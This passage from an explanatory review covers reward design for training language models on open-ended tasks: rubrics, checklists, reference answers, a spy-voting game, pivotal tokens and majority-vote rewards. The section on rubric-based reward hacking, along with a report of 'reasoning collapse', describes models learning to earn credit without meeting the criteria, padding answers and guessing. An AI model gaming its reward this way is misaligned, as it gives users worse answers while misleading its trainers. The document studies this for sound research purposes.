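| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
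| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer raised the score by about eight points over a rating with neither, and adding both raised it by twelve. The paper emphasises that even its weakest rubric method beats ratings with a reference, but the margin is 0.3 points.

In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating. This did better in the main experiments than the weighted sum, which the paper describes as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. The simple formula for the expected reward therefore doesn't apply to the most successful version, because the judge determines how the criteria are combined. GPT-4o mini supplied both the training rewards and the grades in the main experiments, so some of the gains may reflect that model's preferences.

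In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on everyday requests. To write a checklist, their system collects responses of varying quality from four small models. A larger model then lists the ways a response could fail, phrases each as a yes-or-no question, and rates its importance from 0 to 100. The team made checklists for 130,000 instructions this way.

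Their judge scored each item from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no, and they averaged 25 such scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They then used the weighted totals to pick the better of two responses and trained with DPO. The table compares this method with two other ways of picking the better response. The AlpacaEval column gives length-controlled win rates.

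| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist beat the same judge without one on all five benchmarks, which is good evidence that it helps. It also beat the reward model on the first three, which measure how well responses obey specific constraints. On the last two, where a judge picks the better response overall, the reward model did slightly or clearly better. So checklists seem best at what people can state as requirements, and the claim in the paper's title holds for only part of what people want. Grading also took a lot of computing time, 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end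 processors, or 40 hours with five scores per item instead of 25.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

In early runs, Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added to every checklist a "universal requirement" that the response address the request directly, without excess or off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

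Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of such failures. A judge may give credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet, or a rubric may leave out something that matters. To study the judge's errors, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for and calculated the share of that credit that three frontier models all rejected.

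With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of what the model was newly learning was how to pass checks without meeting them. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The mistakes fell into three types that were about equally common. The judge accepted part of a compound criterion as the whole, credited a claim the response only implied, or accepted something on the same topic in place of the exact point. The last type is hard to prevent by rewording a rubric, but splitting compound criteria might prevent some of the first.

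A better judge didn't solve the other problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier models compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

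One proposed explanation is that listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. In a sample of rubrics for 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or whether the response left something out. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

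*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the expected reward however hard it is to meet, so a model can make up for missing the decisive point by meeting several easy ones. The paper tests this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it.

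Training had the expected effect. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Coverage is the share of points earned on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is scored on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
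| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shorter answers barely helped, but grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. In the two-criteria example, grouping would give A an expected reward of 2/3 and B 1/3, so it rewards meeting both criteria at once, which separate pass rates don't measure. The last row adds clauses that void a whole group if the answer has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care.

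All these versions still score far below the untrained model on appropriateness, so the weighted sum can't be the only problem. Missing criteria probably explain some of the remaining gap, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue. Adding unrequested material also still raises the reward when criteria are grouped, because the group scores are added together. Imitating a set of existing good responses, with no reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

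The same training didn't hurt everywhere. In creative writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points, and two judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one of those judges preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so it is hard to say whether training made the answers better or worse.

Another remedy is to keep changing the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) delete a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, using the same deletions for every response to a prompt. On average this favours the same responses as the full rubric, but no single criterion counts at every step. Late in training, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with about half the criteria deleted scored 30.1 on medical questions and 57.4 on science, compared with 28.2 and 50.4 with the full rubric. A stronger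 judge not used in training gave these scores.

But without any deletions, the model had reached 31.2 and 67.5 earlier in training, before its scores fell. Stopping at the right moment would have worked better than dropout. However, the training judge's score kept rising throughout, so only scores from the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much per token, could show when to stop.

### Comparing a response with a reference answer

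A judge can also use a reference answer without first turning it into criteria. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with 11 open models as judges and five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two responses. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote most of the references. With the team's own prompts, seeing a reference raised the judges' agreement with people from 73.7% to 79.1%.

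Much of the gain depended on telling the judge how to use the reference. Just adding it to an existing prompt gave 74.0%. The benefit also varied between datasets. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, the best prompt without a reference reached 76.5%, and the team's prompt with one reached 76.7%.

Shi and colleagues then trained two small models, first to imitate references from DeepSeek-V3 and then with DPO. For the DPO preferences, each model judged pairs of its own responses with the reference as a guide. Scores were an average of 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than with the same procedure but no references during judging. The results were about as good as with a specialised reward model, which must itself be trained on preference labels.

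Good advice often differs from the reference answer, whereas a correct maths answer can differ from the key only in notation. Suppose the reference for the brother's question recommends a kind refusal, and a model writes an equally thoughtful letter that recommends lending with written terms. The team instructs judges to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, so a judge that follows the instructions closely would mark the model's letter down. The score then partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference. This can happen even if references make judges more accurate on average, because most pairs of answers in a test set may differ in ways that the reference settles, such as a factual error.

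Turning the reference answer into a rubric doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In the bicarbonate rubric, the reference answer's dose of 150 milliequivalents became an essential criterion. That may be right for a dose, but the same procedure could make "advises the user to refuse" essential in a rubric for the loan. It would help to use several references that take different positions and give credit for matching any of them, but someone would still have to decide which positions are acceptable.

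*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares several rewards, including measures of resemblance to a reference response, for training a 3-billion-parameter model on explanations, instructions and long texts. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a response shares with the reference, in the same order but possibly with gaps. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it can recognise some paraphrases. PrefBERT, the paper's own scorer, is a 150-million-parameter model trained on 19,000 examples in which people had rated a response against a reference from 1 to 5. It learns to predict each rating s, rescaled to (s − 1)/4. GPT-4 rated the trained models' responses on the same five-point scale.

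| Training method | Average rating | Rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 53% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 41% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 48% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 71% |
| Reward model without references | 3.99 | 72% |
| Imitating the references | 2.59 | 14% |

Rewarding similar wording made the model worse than it was before training. Training it to imitate the references worked worst of all, which suggests that the references weren't very good. Many came from Reddit or an older OpenAI model. PrefBERT did much better with the same references, so it must have learned something about quality beyond resemblance. It matched a reward model 20 times its size, and people found the responses of the model trained with that larger reward model verbose.

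PrefBERT takes only the reference and the response as input, not the prompt, so it can't check whether a response that differs from the reference still answers the user's question. If the reference recommends refusing the loan, PrefBERT has to score a letter that recommends lending without the user's question as input.

### Turning the task into a game with a known answer

Some tasks can be changed so that an exact answer exists because the training program has hidden it. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang and colleagues do this with a game called SpyRL. For summarisation, it works as follows:

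1. Five copies of a model each receive a long report. One copy, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text masked.
2. All five write a summary.
3. Each copy reads all the summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
4. The program checks the votes against its own record of who the spy was.

A voter earns 1 for a correct vote and 0 for an incorrect one, which is as easy to verify as a multiple-choice answer. Writers earn more if they attract fewer votes. If the spy gets m votes and the four others get m₁ to m₄, with an average of m̄, then

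spy's reward = −β · (m − m̄),

reward of writer j = (β/4) · (m − m̄) − λ · (mⱼ − m̄),

where β and λ set the strength of the two effects. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one other writer gets two. The spy earns −2.5, the suspected writer −0.875, and the other three 1.125 each. The five rewards always add up to zero.

Only the voters' reward is verifiable, though. A writer's reward depends on the voters' judgments, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable". The hidden fact is used to train the voters, who then judge the writing much as a preference model would. This is still useful because the voters can improve as judges without human labels.

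Whether winning tracks quality depends on what the voters notice. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the five outputs in each of 100 summary games and 100 story games. Outputs with more votes ranked lower on average. Part of this correlation arises because the spy has less information, and so tends to write worse and attract votes. Comparing the four writers who saw the whole input is more relevant to training, because the model also sees the whole input in the real task.

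Results outside the game are stronger evidence. Ten PhD students compared responses to 400 creative-writing prompts without knowing which model wrote each response. They preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model to the original in 80% of comparisons on one benchmark and 85% on the other. GPT-4o also compared SpyRL with a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric verdicts, and preferred SpyRL overall in just under half of comparisons (48.9% and 48.2%). SpyRL did better on novelty and emotion and worse on coherence and consistency. The rubric verdicts cost about $900, while the game needed no outside judge.

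This works better when the voters keep learning. In a maths version of the game, training with fixed voters raised accuracy on a standard test from 68.2% to 72.3%, compared with 79.5% when the voters trained too. Skill at the game doesn't carry over to every task. The model trained on summaries won 59.1% of creative-writing comparisons against the original model, but the one trained on maths won only 40.9%.

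For the brother's question, the program could hide from one copy the fact that this is the third loan. A letter that ignored the earlier loans would then attract votes as the spy's, and the model would learn to use everything the user had told it. But missing information doesn't make a letter less kind, so voters rewarded only for finding the spy would learn to ignore tone. A contemptuous letter that mentioned all three loans could do as well as a considerate one.

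## How can a reasoning step be credited when the final answer has no key?

All the rewards described so far apply to a finished response. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and GRPO gives them all the same advantage. This works on average because a step that makes no difference turns up about equally often in good and bad responses, but it is a slow way to find the few steps that matter.

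If the task has an answer key, a trainer can measure a step directly. The trainer stops a solution partway, has the model finish it many times from that point, and takes the share of correct completions as that point's value. If 20 of 32 completions are correct, the value is about 0.63. If the model then adds one more sentence and only 8 of 32 new completions are correct, the value has dropped to 0.25, and the sentence was probably a bad step.

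### Finding the tokens that matter

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues used such values to train Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). Their method, pivotal token search, looks for single tokens that sharply change the chance of success.

They illustrate it with a maths problem that GPT-4o solved 31% of the time. They sampled 529 completions after each token of one solution to estimate the chance of success from that point. When the model happened to write "negative", success went from unlikely to likely. Later it wrote "(a", which it did only 12% of the time at that point, and this put the solution at risk again. If a trainer used the whole solution as the preferred response in DPO, training would strongly raise the probability of "(a" because it was so improbable, even though it had made success less likely.

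The search compares the values at the two ends of a solution. If they differ by more than a threshold, it splits the text in half and repeats the comparison on each half, down to single tokens. Finding one pivotal token among 1,024 takes about ten splits. The search can miss two tokens whose effects cancel, because the values at the ends then look the same. Each pivotal token becomes a training pair. The prompt is the text before it, the preferred response is a token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is a token that lowers it.

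Abdin and colleagues kept only questions with a success probability p between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. The value at any point is the average of the possible values one token later, so the squared changes along a solution add up, on average, to the variance of the final mark, p(1 − p). A solution can therefore contain, on average, at most about six changes of 0.2 or more when p = 0.5 (0.25/0.04), and at most about one when p = 0.05.

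The team used the search only where a program or an answer key could check the result. For other prompts, GPT-4o scored whole responses for accuracy, style and detail. The table shows Phi-4's scores after training on each kind of pair. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark on which a GPT-4 model judges the responses.

| Preference training | MATH | GPQA | Arena-Hard |
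|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 47.3 | 56.7 |
| Pivotal tokens | 80.5 | 53.6 | 66.5 |
| Judged responses | 77.6 | 52.4 | 69.8 |
| Both | 80.4 | 56.1 | 75.4 |

Pivotal tokens improved maths more than judged responses did, but improved chat less. They still raised the chat score by almost ten points, even though only about 1% of the pivotal-token pairs came from outside multiple choice, maths and code.

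### What the same measurement costs without a key

Suppose a model has half-written two letters about the brother's loan, one leaning towards refusal and the other towards lending, and a trainer wants to know which is the better start. The model finishes each letter 32 times. If these were maths solutions, the trainer could compare the two starts by checking 64 final answers against a key. The letters have no key, so comparing every completion of one with every completion of the other takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 judgements. If the trainer trusts a single score per response, 64 scores are enough.

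A trainer can avoid most of those 1,024 judgements. Pairing each completion with one completion from the other letter takes only 32 comparisons and still gives the right win rate on average. The table shows the standard error of the estimated win rate when both starts are equally good. The calculation assumes a pass rate of one half for the maths problem and, for the letters, a judge who ranks responses consistently.

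| Method | Checks or judgements | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 64 | 6.3 |
| One trusted score per response | 64 | 7.3 |
| All pairs | 1,024 | 7.3 |
| Each completion in one pair | 32 | 8.8 |

The extra 992 comparisons help little because they reuse the same 64 completions. They would help more if the judge were less consistent, because they would also average out its random errors.

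The definition of a step's value doesn't require a key. A trainer could measure the value as the expected preference for the step's completions over a fixed set of other responses. The harder problem is the judge's bias. If a judge favours long letters, the highest-valued step will often be the one that commits the model to writing a long letter.

### An answer can follow from many traces

Preference training of reasoning models runs into a related difficulty. DPO needs the probability that the model gives to each answer. For a model that reasons first, this is a sum over every reasoning trace r that could lead to answer y:

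π(y | x) = Σ π(r | x) · π(y | x, r).

As with a reasoning model's pass rate, there are far too many traces to sum over. The usual shortcut replaces the probability of the answer with the joint probability of the answer and the one trace the model happened to write.

At the start of training, this shortcut gives the right update on average. Traces that come with a given answer appear in proportion to how much they contribute to its probability, so their updates average to the update for the full sum. But a single trace is a noisy sample. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the noise in three reasoning models by sampling five responses per question. The variance of a response's log-probability was 1.2 to 10.2 times as high with reasoning switched on as with it off.

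Their method, Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO), mixes two estimates of the gradient:

combined gradient = α · (gradient with a sampled trace) + (1 − α) · (gradient with an empty trace).

The empty-trace estimate comes from responses the model writes with its reasoning switched off. It has no noise from the choice of trace, but it's biased because it leaves out the reasoning. Mixing it with the estimate that uses traces, which gets weight α, multiplies the variance due to traces by α², so α = 0.5 cuts that variance to a quarter.

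Zhu and colleagues also derive the best α. If the sampled-trace estimate is unbiased with variance V, and the empty-trace estimate has bias B and no noise, their formula reduces to

α = B² / (B² + V).

This has the same form as the weight that *ABC-Align* uses to correct a judge with a few human labels. With the best α, the mixture is never less accurate than either estimate alone. But finding B requires the true gradient, which nobody can compute, so the experiments use α = 0.5. The guarantee doesn't hold at that setting, and the mixture is less accurate than the sampled trace alone if B² is more than three times V.

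The models wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model given only the final answers picked the best and worst. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard with reasoning switched on. The baseline is the better of DPO and its variant SimPO.

| Model | Variance with reasoning ÷ variance without | Best baseline | BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 10.2 | 19.1% | 24.2% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3.7 | 5.5% | 8.7% |
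| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 69.2% | 71.5% |

The gain is largest where traces add the most noise, as the theory would suggest, but this pattern rests on only three models. A simpler explanation is that the extra pairs written without reasoning might have helped even if noise were not a problem. With α = 0.5, the combined loss is ordinary DPO on a dataset that gives those pairs half the weight. Average scores on six maths benchmarks also rose by 1.4 to 4.0 points over the untrained models, so training on general conversation didn't damage the models' reasoning.

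Reducing noise in the gradient still doesn't show which traces were good. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that preference training may teach models little about their traces. They studied models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. Training on response pairs that shared a trace and differed only in the answer reduced these errors about as much as training on pairs that differed in both trace and answer.

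They therefore added a second loss, which keeps the preferred answer fixed and changes the trace. It rewards the model for giving that answer a higher probability after a good trace than after a corrupted one. They corrupted traces by deleting the 20% of tokens most tied to the picture. On one test of invented objects, where lower is better, a model that began at 36.7 scored 40.0 after ordinary preference training and 21.7 with the added loss.

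The new loss changes how strongly the answer depends on the trace, but the model still learns to write good traces through ordinary DPO. A verifier guided the search for those traces by checking their logic, their consistency with the picture and whether the answer was correct. To train a model on loan advice this way, a trainer would need a comparable judge of reasoning.

### Rewarding a trace for making a reference answer likely

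If each prompt comes with a reference answer y*, a trainer can score a trace by how probable it makes that answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive this reward in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, and call the method VeriFree. Suppose only one answer is correct and there is only one way to write it. After trace z, the chance that the model's own answer is correct is then π(y* | x, z), so

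pass rate = average of π(y* | x, z) over traces z.

Training maximises this average. It needs no checker because the model never writes an answer. Instead, the training program puts the reference answer after the trace and reads the probability the model gives to each of the answer's tokens, much as an evaluator can read the probability of a letter in multiple choice. If the reference answer's probability is 0.62, the trace's reward is 0.62. If the model wrote its own answers, a checker would give a reward of 1 in 62% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average reward is the same, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the gradient is never noisier than it would be with a checker.

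On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 67.2%, while one trained with a model as the checker scored 65.9%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 46.9% and 47.0%. But Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens.

Longer answers cause trouble because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) gives an example with three tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.006. If the first rises to 0.05, perhaps because the model gives slightly more probability to the reference's choice of synonym, the product is five times as high, but the mean of the three probabilities rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

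RLPR therefore uses the mean as its reward. The mean is the share of the reference's tokens that the model would guess correctly given all the earlier ones, rather than a pass rate. RLPR also subtracts the reference's score without any reasoning, so it credits a trace only for what the trace adds. Over seven reasoning benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6 with RLPR, 52.0 with a trained checker and 49.4 with VeriFree. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree themselves, on a model that VeriFree's developers had not used.

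A third option is the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, with a method called JEPO. They would like to maximise the log-probability of the reference averaged over all traces, but they can't estimate its gradient without bias. Instead they use Jensen's inequality:

log(average of π(y* | x, z)) ≥ average of log π(y* | x, z).

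If two equally common traces give the reference answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the log of the average probability is log 0.255 = −1.37, while the average of the log probabilities is −2.65. Averaging the probabilities over several traces before taking the logarithm narrows this gap. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO matched training with a checker on maths problems. On long proofs that no program could check, it made the reference proofs more probable than imitation did.

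*RLP* (2025) applies the same inequality to reasoning during pretraining and shows that the two sides are equal only when every trace gives the same probability, as happens when the model ignores its trace. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the log-probability, but it places the reference inside the box that marks a final answer, which suits short answers best.

### What happens with long answers

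Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. On maths problems with short answers, all of them worked about as well as a checker when the model always chose its most probable token. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on long proofs and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Perplexity measures how unlikely the reference answer is under the model, and lower is better. Trace lengths are in tokens and include a few formatting tokens.

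| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: trace length | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| Imitation, no trace | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

Using the plain probability of the reference as the reward taught the model nothing about proofs. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 100-token reference has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, so every trace earns practically zero. The other rewards did no better than imitation, and they reached that level by almost eliminating the reasoning.

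Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. Before training, longer traces tended to make the reference less probable, which would push the model towards short ones. The same thing happened on maths problems, but there the traces grew back. A bonus for length or a stronger KL penalty kept the traces long but made the results worse. More training might help, since Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long when they beat imitation. Nobody judged the quality of the responses in this comparison, so it shows only that reasoning did not make the references easier to predict.

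For open-ended requests, this reward also undervalues good answers that differ from the reference, as a judge who marks against a reference can. Suppose one trace leads to a letter like the reference 60% of the time and to a poor letter 40% of the time. Another leads to an equally good but different letter 90% of the time, to one like the reference 5% of the time, and to a poor letter 5% of the time. The second trace produces a good letter 95% of the time, but its reference-based reward is only 0.05, compared with 0.60 for the first. This example understates the problem because it treats all letters like the reference as one answer, while the actual reward depends on the exact wording.

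When a question has only a few correct answers, a trainer can list them. Zhou and colleagues added alternative forms of correct maths answers, such as 1.6 for 8/5, and saw slight improvements. A task such as writing a letter has too many good answers to list. Using several reference answers would help, but a model that maximises their average log-probability learns to write like their authors, whereas an expected preference would reward it for writing better than they do.

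### Does reasoning help on open-ended tasks at all?

A trainer can also let the model reason and reward only the final response. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) did this in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, using GRPO and a reward model trained on human preferences. For each model that reasoned before answering, they trained a matching one that did not. The table shows average scores on three chat benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100. Before this training, the first four models learned to imitate responses from Google's Gemini, with or without a simulated reasoning trace.

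| Starting model | Before GRPO: no reasoning | Before GRPO: reasoning | After GRPO: no reasoning | After GRPO: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no imitation | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no imitation | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

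After training, the reasoning model scored 3 to 8 points higher in all six pairs. In the first two rows, the lead was larger before GRPO, so it came from imitating Gemini's reasoning. In the other four, GRPO created or widened the lead. Creative writing improved in five of the six pairs. Models trained to reason about maths scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than the ones Bhaskar and colleagues trained. Model judges produced the chat scores, so it is uncertain how well these gains reflect what people would prefer.

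*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. The study used four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix, such as deciding whether a user's query is sensitive, with human judgements as the labels. Each entry below gives the macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", first without reasoning and then with it.

| Task | Leading commercial model | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
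|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.901 → 0.887 | 0.707 → 0.724 | 0.748 → 0.805 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.622 → 0.619 | 0.555 → 0.646 | 0.561 → 0.520 |
| Response quality (text) | 0.892 → 0.876 | 0.402 → 0.465 | 0.458 → 0.512 |
| Response quality (ID) | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.505 → 0.518 | 0.544 → 0.539 |

Reasoning helped in seven of the twelve cases, although the paper emphasises the losses. The commercial model's losses were small, but they were larger when it took a majority vote over eight answers. On response sensitivity, the vote scored 0.690 without reasoning and 0.574 with it.

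Training with GRPO on the labels improved Mistral on all four tasks but made Qwen worse on three. On query sensitivity, Qwen's responses shrank from about 300 tokens to 170 and its score fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Dong and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and suggest guessing was a quicker way for the model to get reward. A bonus for length alone made Qwen write nonsense up to the 8,192-token limit. When they gave the bonus only for correct answers, up to a target length, the score rose to 0.851.

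They also had a commercial model impersonate 1,500 people as it reasoned. On one of the sensitivity tasks, its score ranged from 0.416 to 0.792 depending on the persona. They attribute the spread to styles of reasoning, but personas also differ in their opinions, and a model playing someone who is hard to offend will disagree with annotators who take offense more easily.

Each item in these subjective tasks has a human label that serves as a key, so a missing key can't explain why reasoning sometimes failed on them. But the remedy, a bonus for correct answers, needs labels, so it is harder to apply where there are none. For a letter about the loan, a judge would have to decide which responses deserve the bonus, and a judge that already favours long responses would reward length twice.

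## Can agreement among samples stand in for correctness?

Without labels or a trusted judge, a developer can ask a model the same question many times and check whether its answers agree. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the model writes several solutions and a program picks the most common final answer. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this method on Google's PaLM 2-L. Compared with a single random solution, voting over eight solutions raised accuracy from 82.9% to 90.4% on GSM8K and from 28.0% to 37.9% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

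Voting helps because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. If a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right, even though most of the model's solutions are wrong. But if a common misreading leads to the same wrong answer 35% of the time, that answer will almost always win a large vote.

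Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case of two possible answers. If each of m solutions is right with probability p, and p is above ½, the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²). If p is below ½, the vote is right with probability at most the same expression. The exact chances that the vote is right are:

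| Chance that one solution is right | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

More samples make the result of the vote more stable, but they can't correct a wrong majority. The developer generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside information, because a wrong answer can win by a wide margin.

### Training on the majority answer

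A trainer can use the most common answer among a model's samples in place of an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with GRPO and call the method test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and a program finds the most common answer. The model then trains on 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for those that match this answer and 0 for the rest. The training problems are the test problems themselves, without their answers. The pass rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a set of 500 MATH problems. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

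At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose ten solutions are all wrong, two of them give 7, and the other eight give eight different numbers. The vote picks 7, so the two solutions that give 7 wrongly earn a 1, and the other eight correctly earn a 0. Eight of the ten rewards are correct, but that 80% accuracy overstates how useful they are. With a real answer key, all ten solutions would earn a 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group, whereas rewards based on the vote train it to answer 7.

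Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH problems and 36.3% on medium-difficulty ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, those solutions averaged 624 tokens and its score on the easiest problems was 71.2%. A model that does worse on easier problems probably has trouble finishing or formatting its answers, and training on a vote among its samples can improve both.

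*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) turns votes into preference pairs. Its method, ScPO, samples eight solutions to each problem and prefers one with the most common answer to one with the least common. It skips problems where the top answer gets less than half the votes, and it gives more weight to pairs with a wider vote margin. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3 8B after two rounds of training.

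| Source of preferences | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Answer key | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Votes did almost as well as the answer key, although the voting method also trained on extra problems written by a model. Accuracy also depended on the share of votes an answer needed for its problem to be kept. In the first round on MATH, a threshold of 10% gave 6,700 pairs and 15.4% accuracy, 50% gave 1,800 pairs and 17.4%, and 70% gave 700 pairs and 14.8%.

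### What happens when the training continues

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what a voting reward does to a model. If a share p of its solutions give the majority answer, the ideal update with KL weight β changes this share to

p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

The denominator is the two-term normalising factor from right-or-wrong rewards, with "matches the majority" in place of "is correct". With β = 1, the majority answer's share rises from 40% to 64%, 83% and then 93% in three steps, whether or not the answer is right. Real steps are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes and each step makes it more common.

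In one study, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on votes among the model's samples worked as well as training on real answers. Then test accuracy fell while agreement among the samples kept rising. Even the most stable settings only delayed this collapse until about 1,000 steps.

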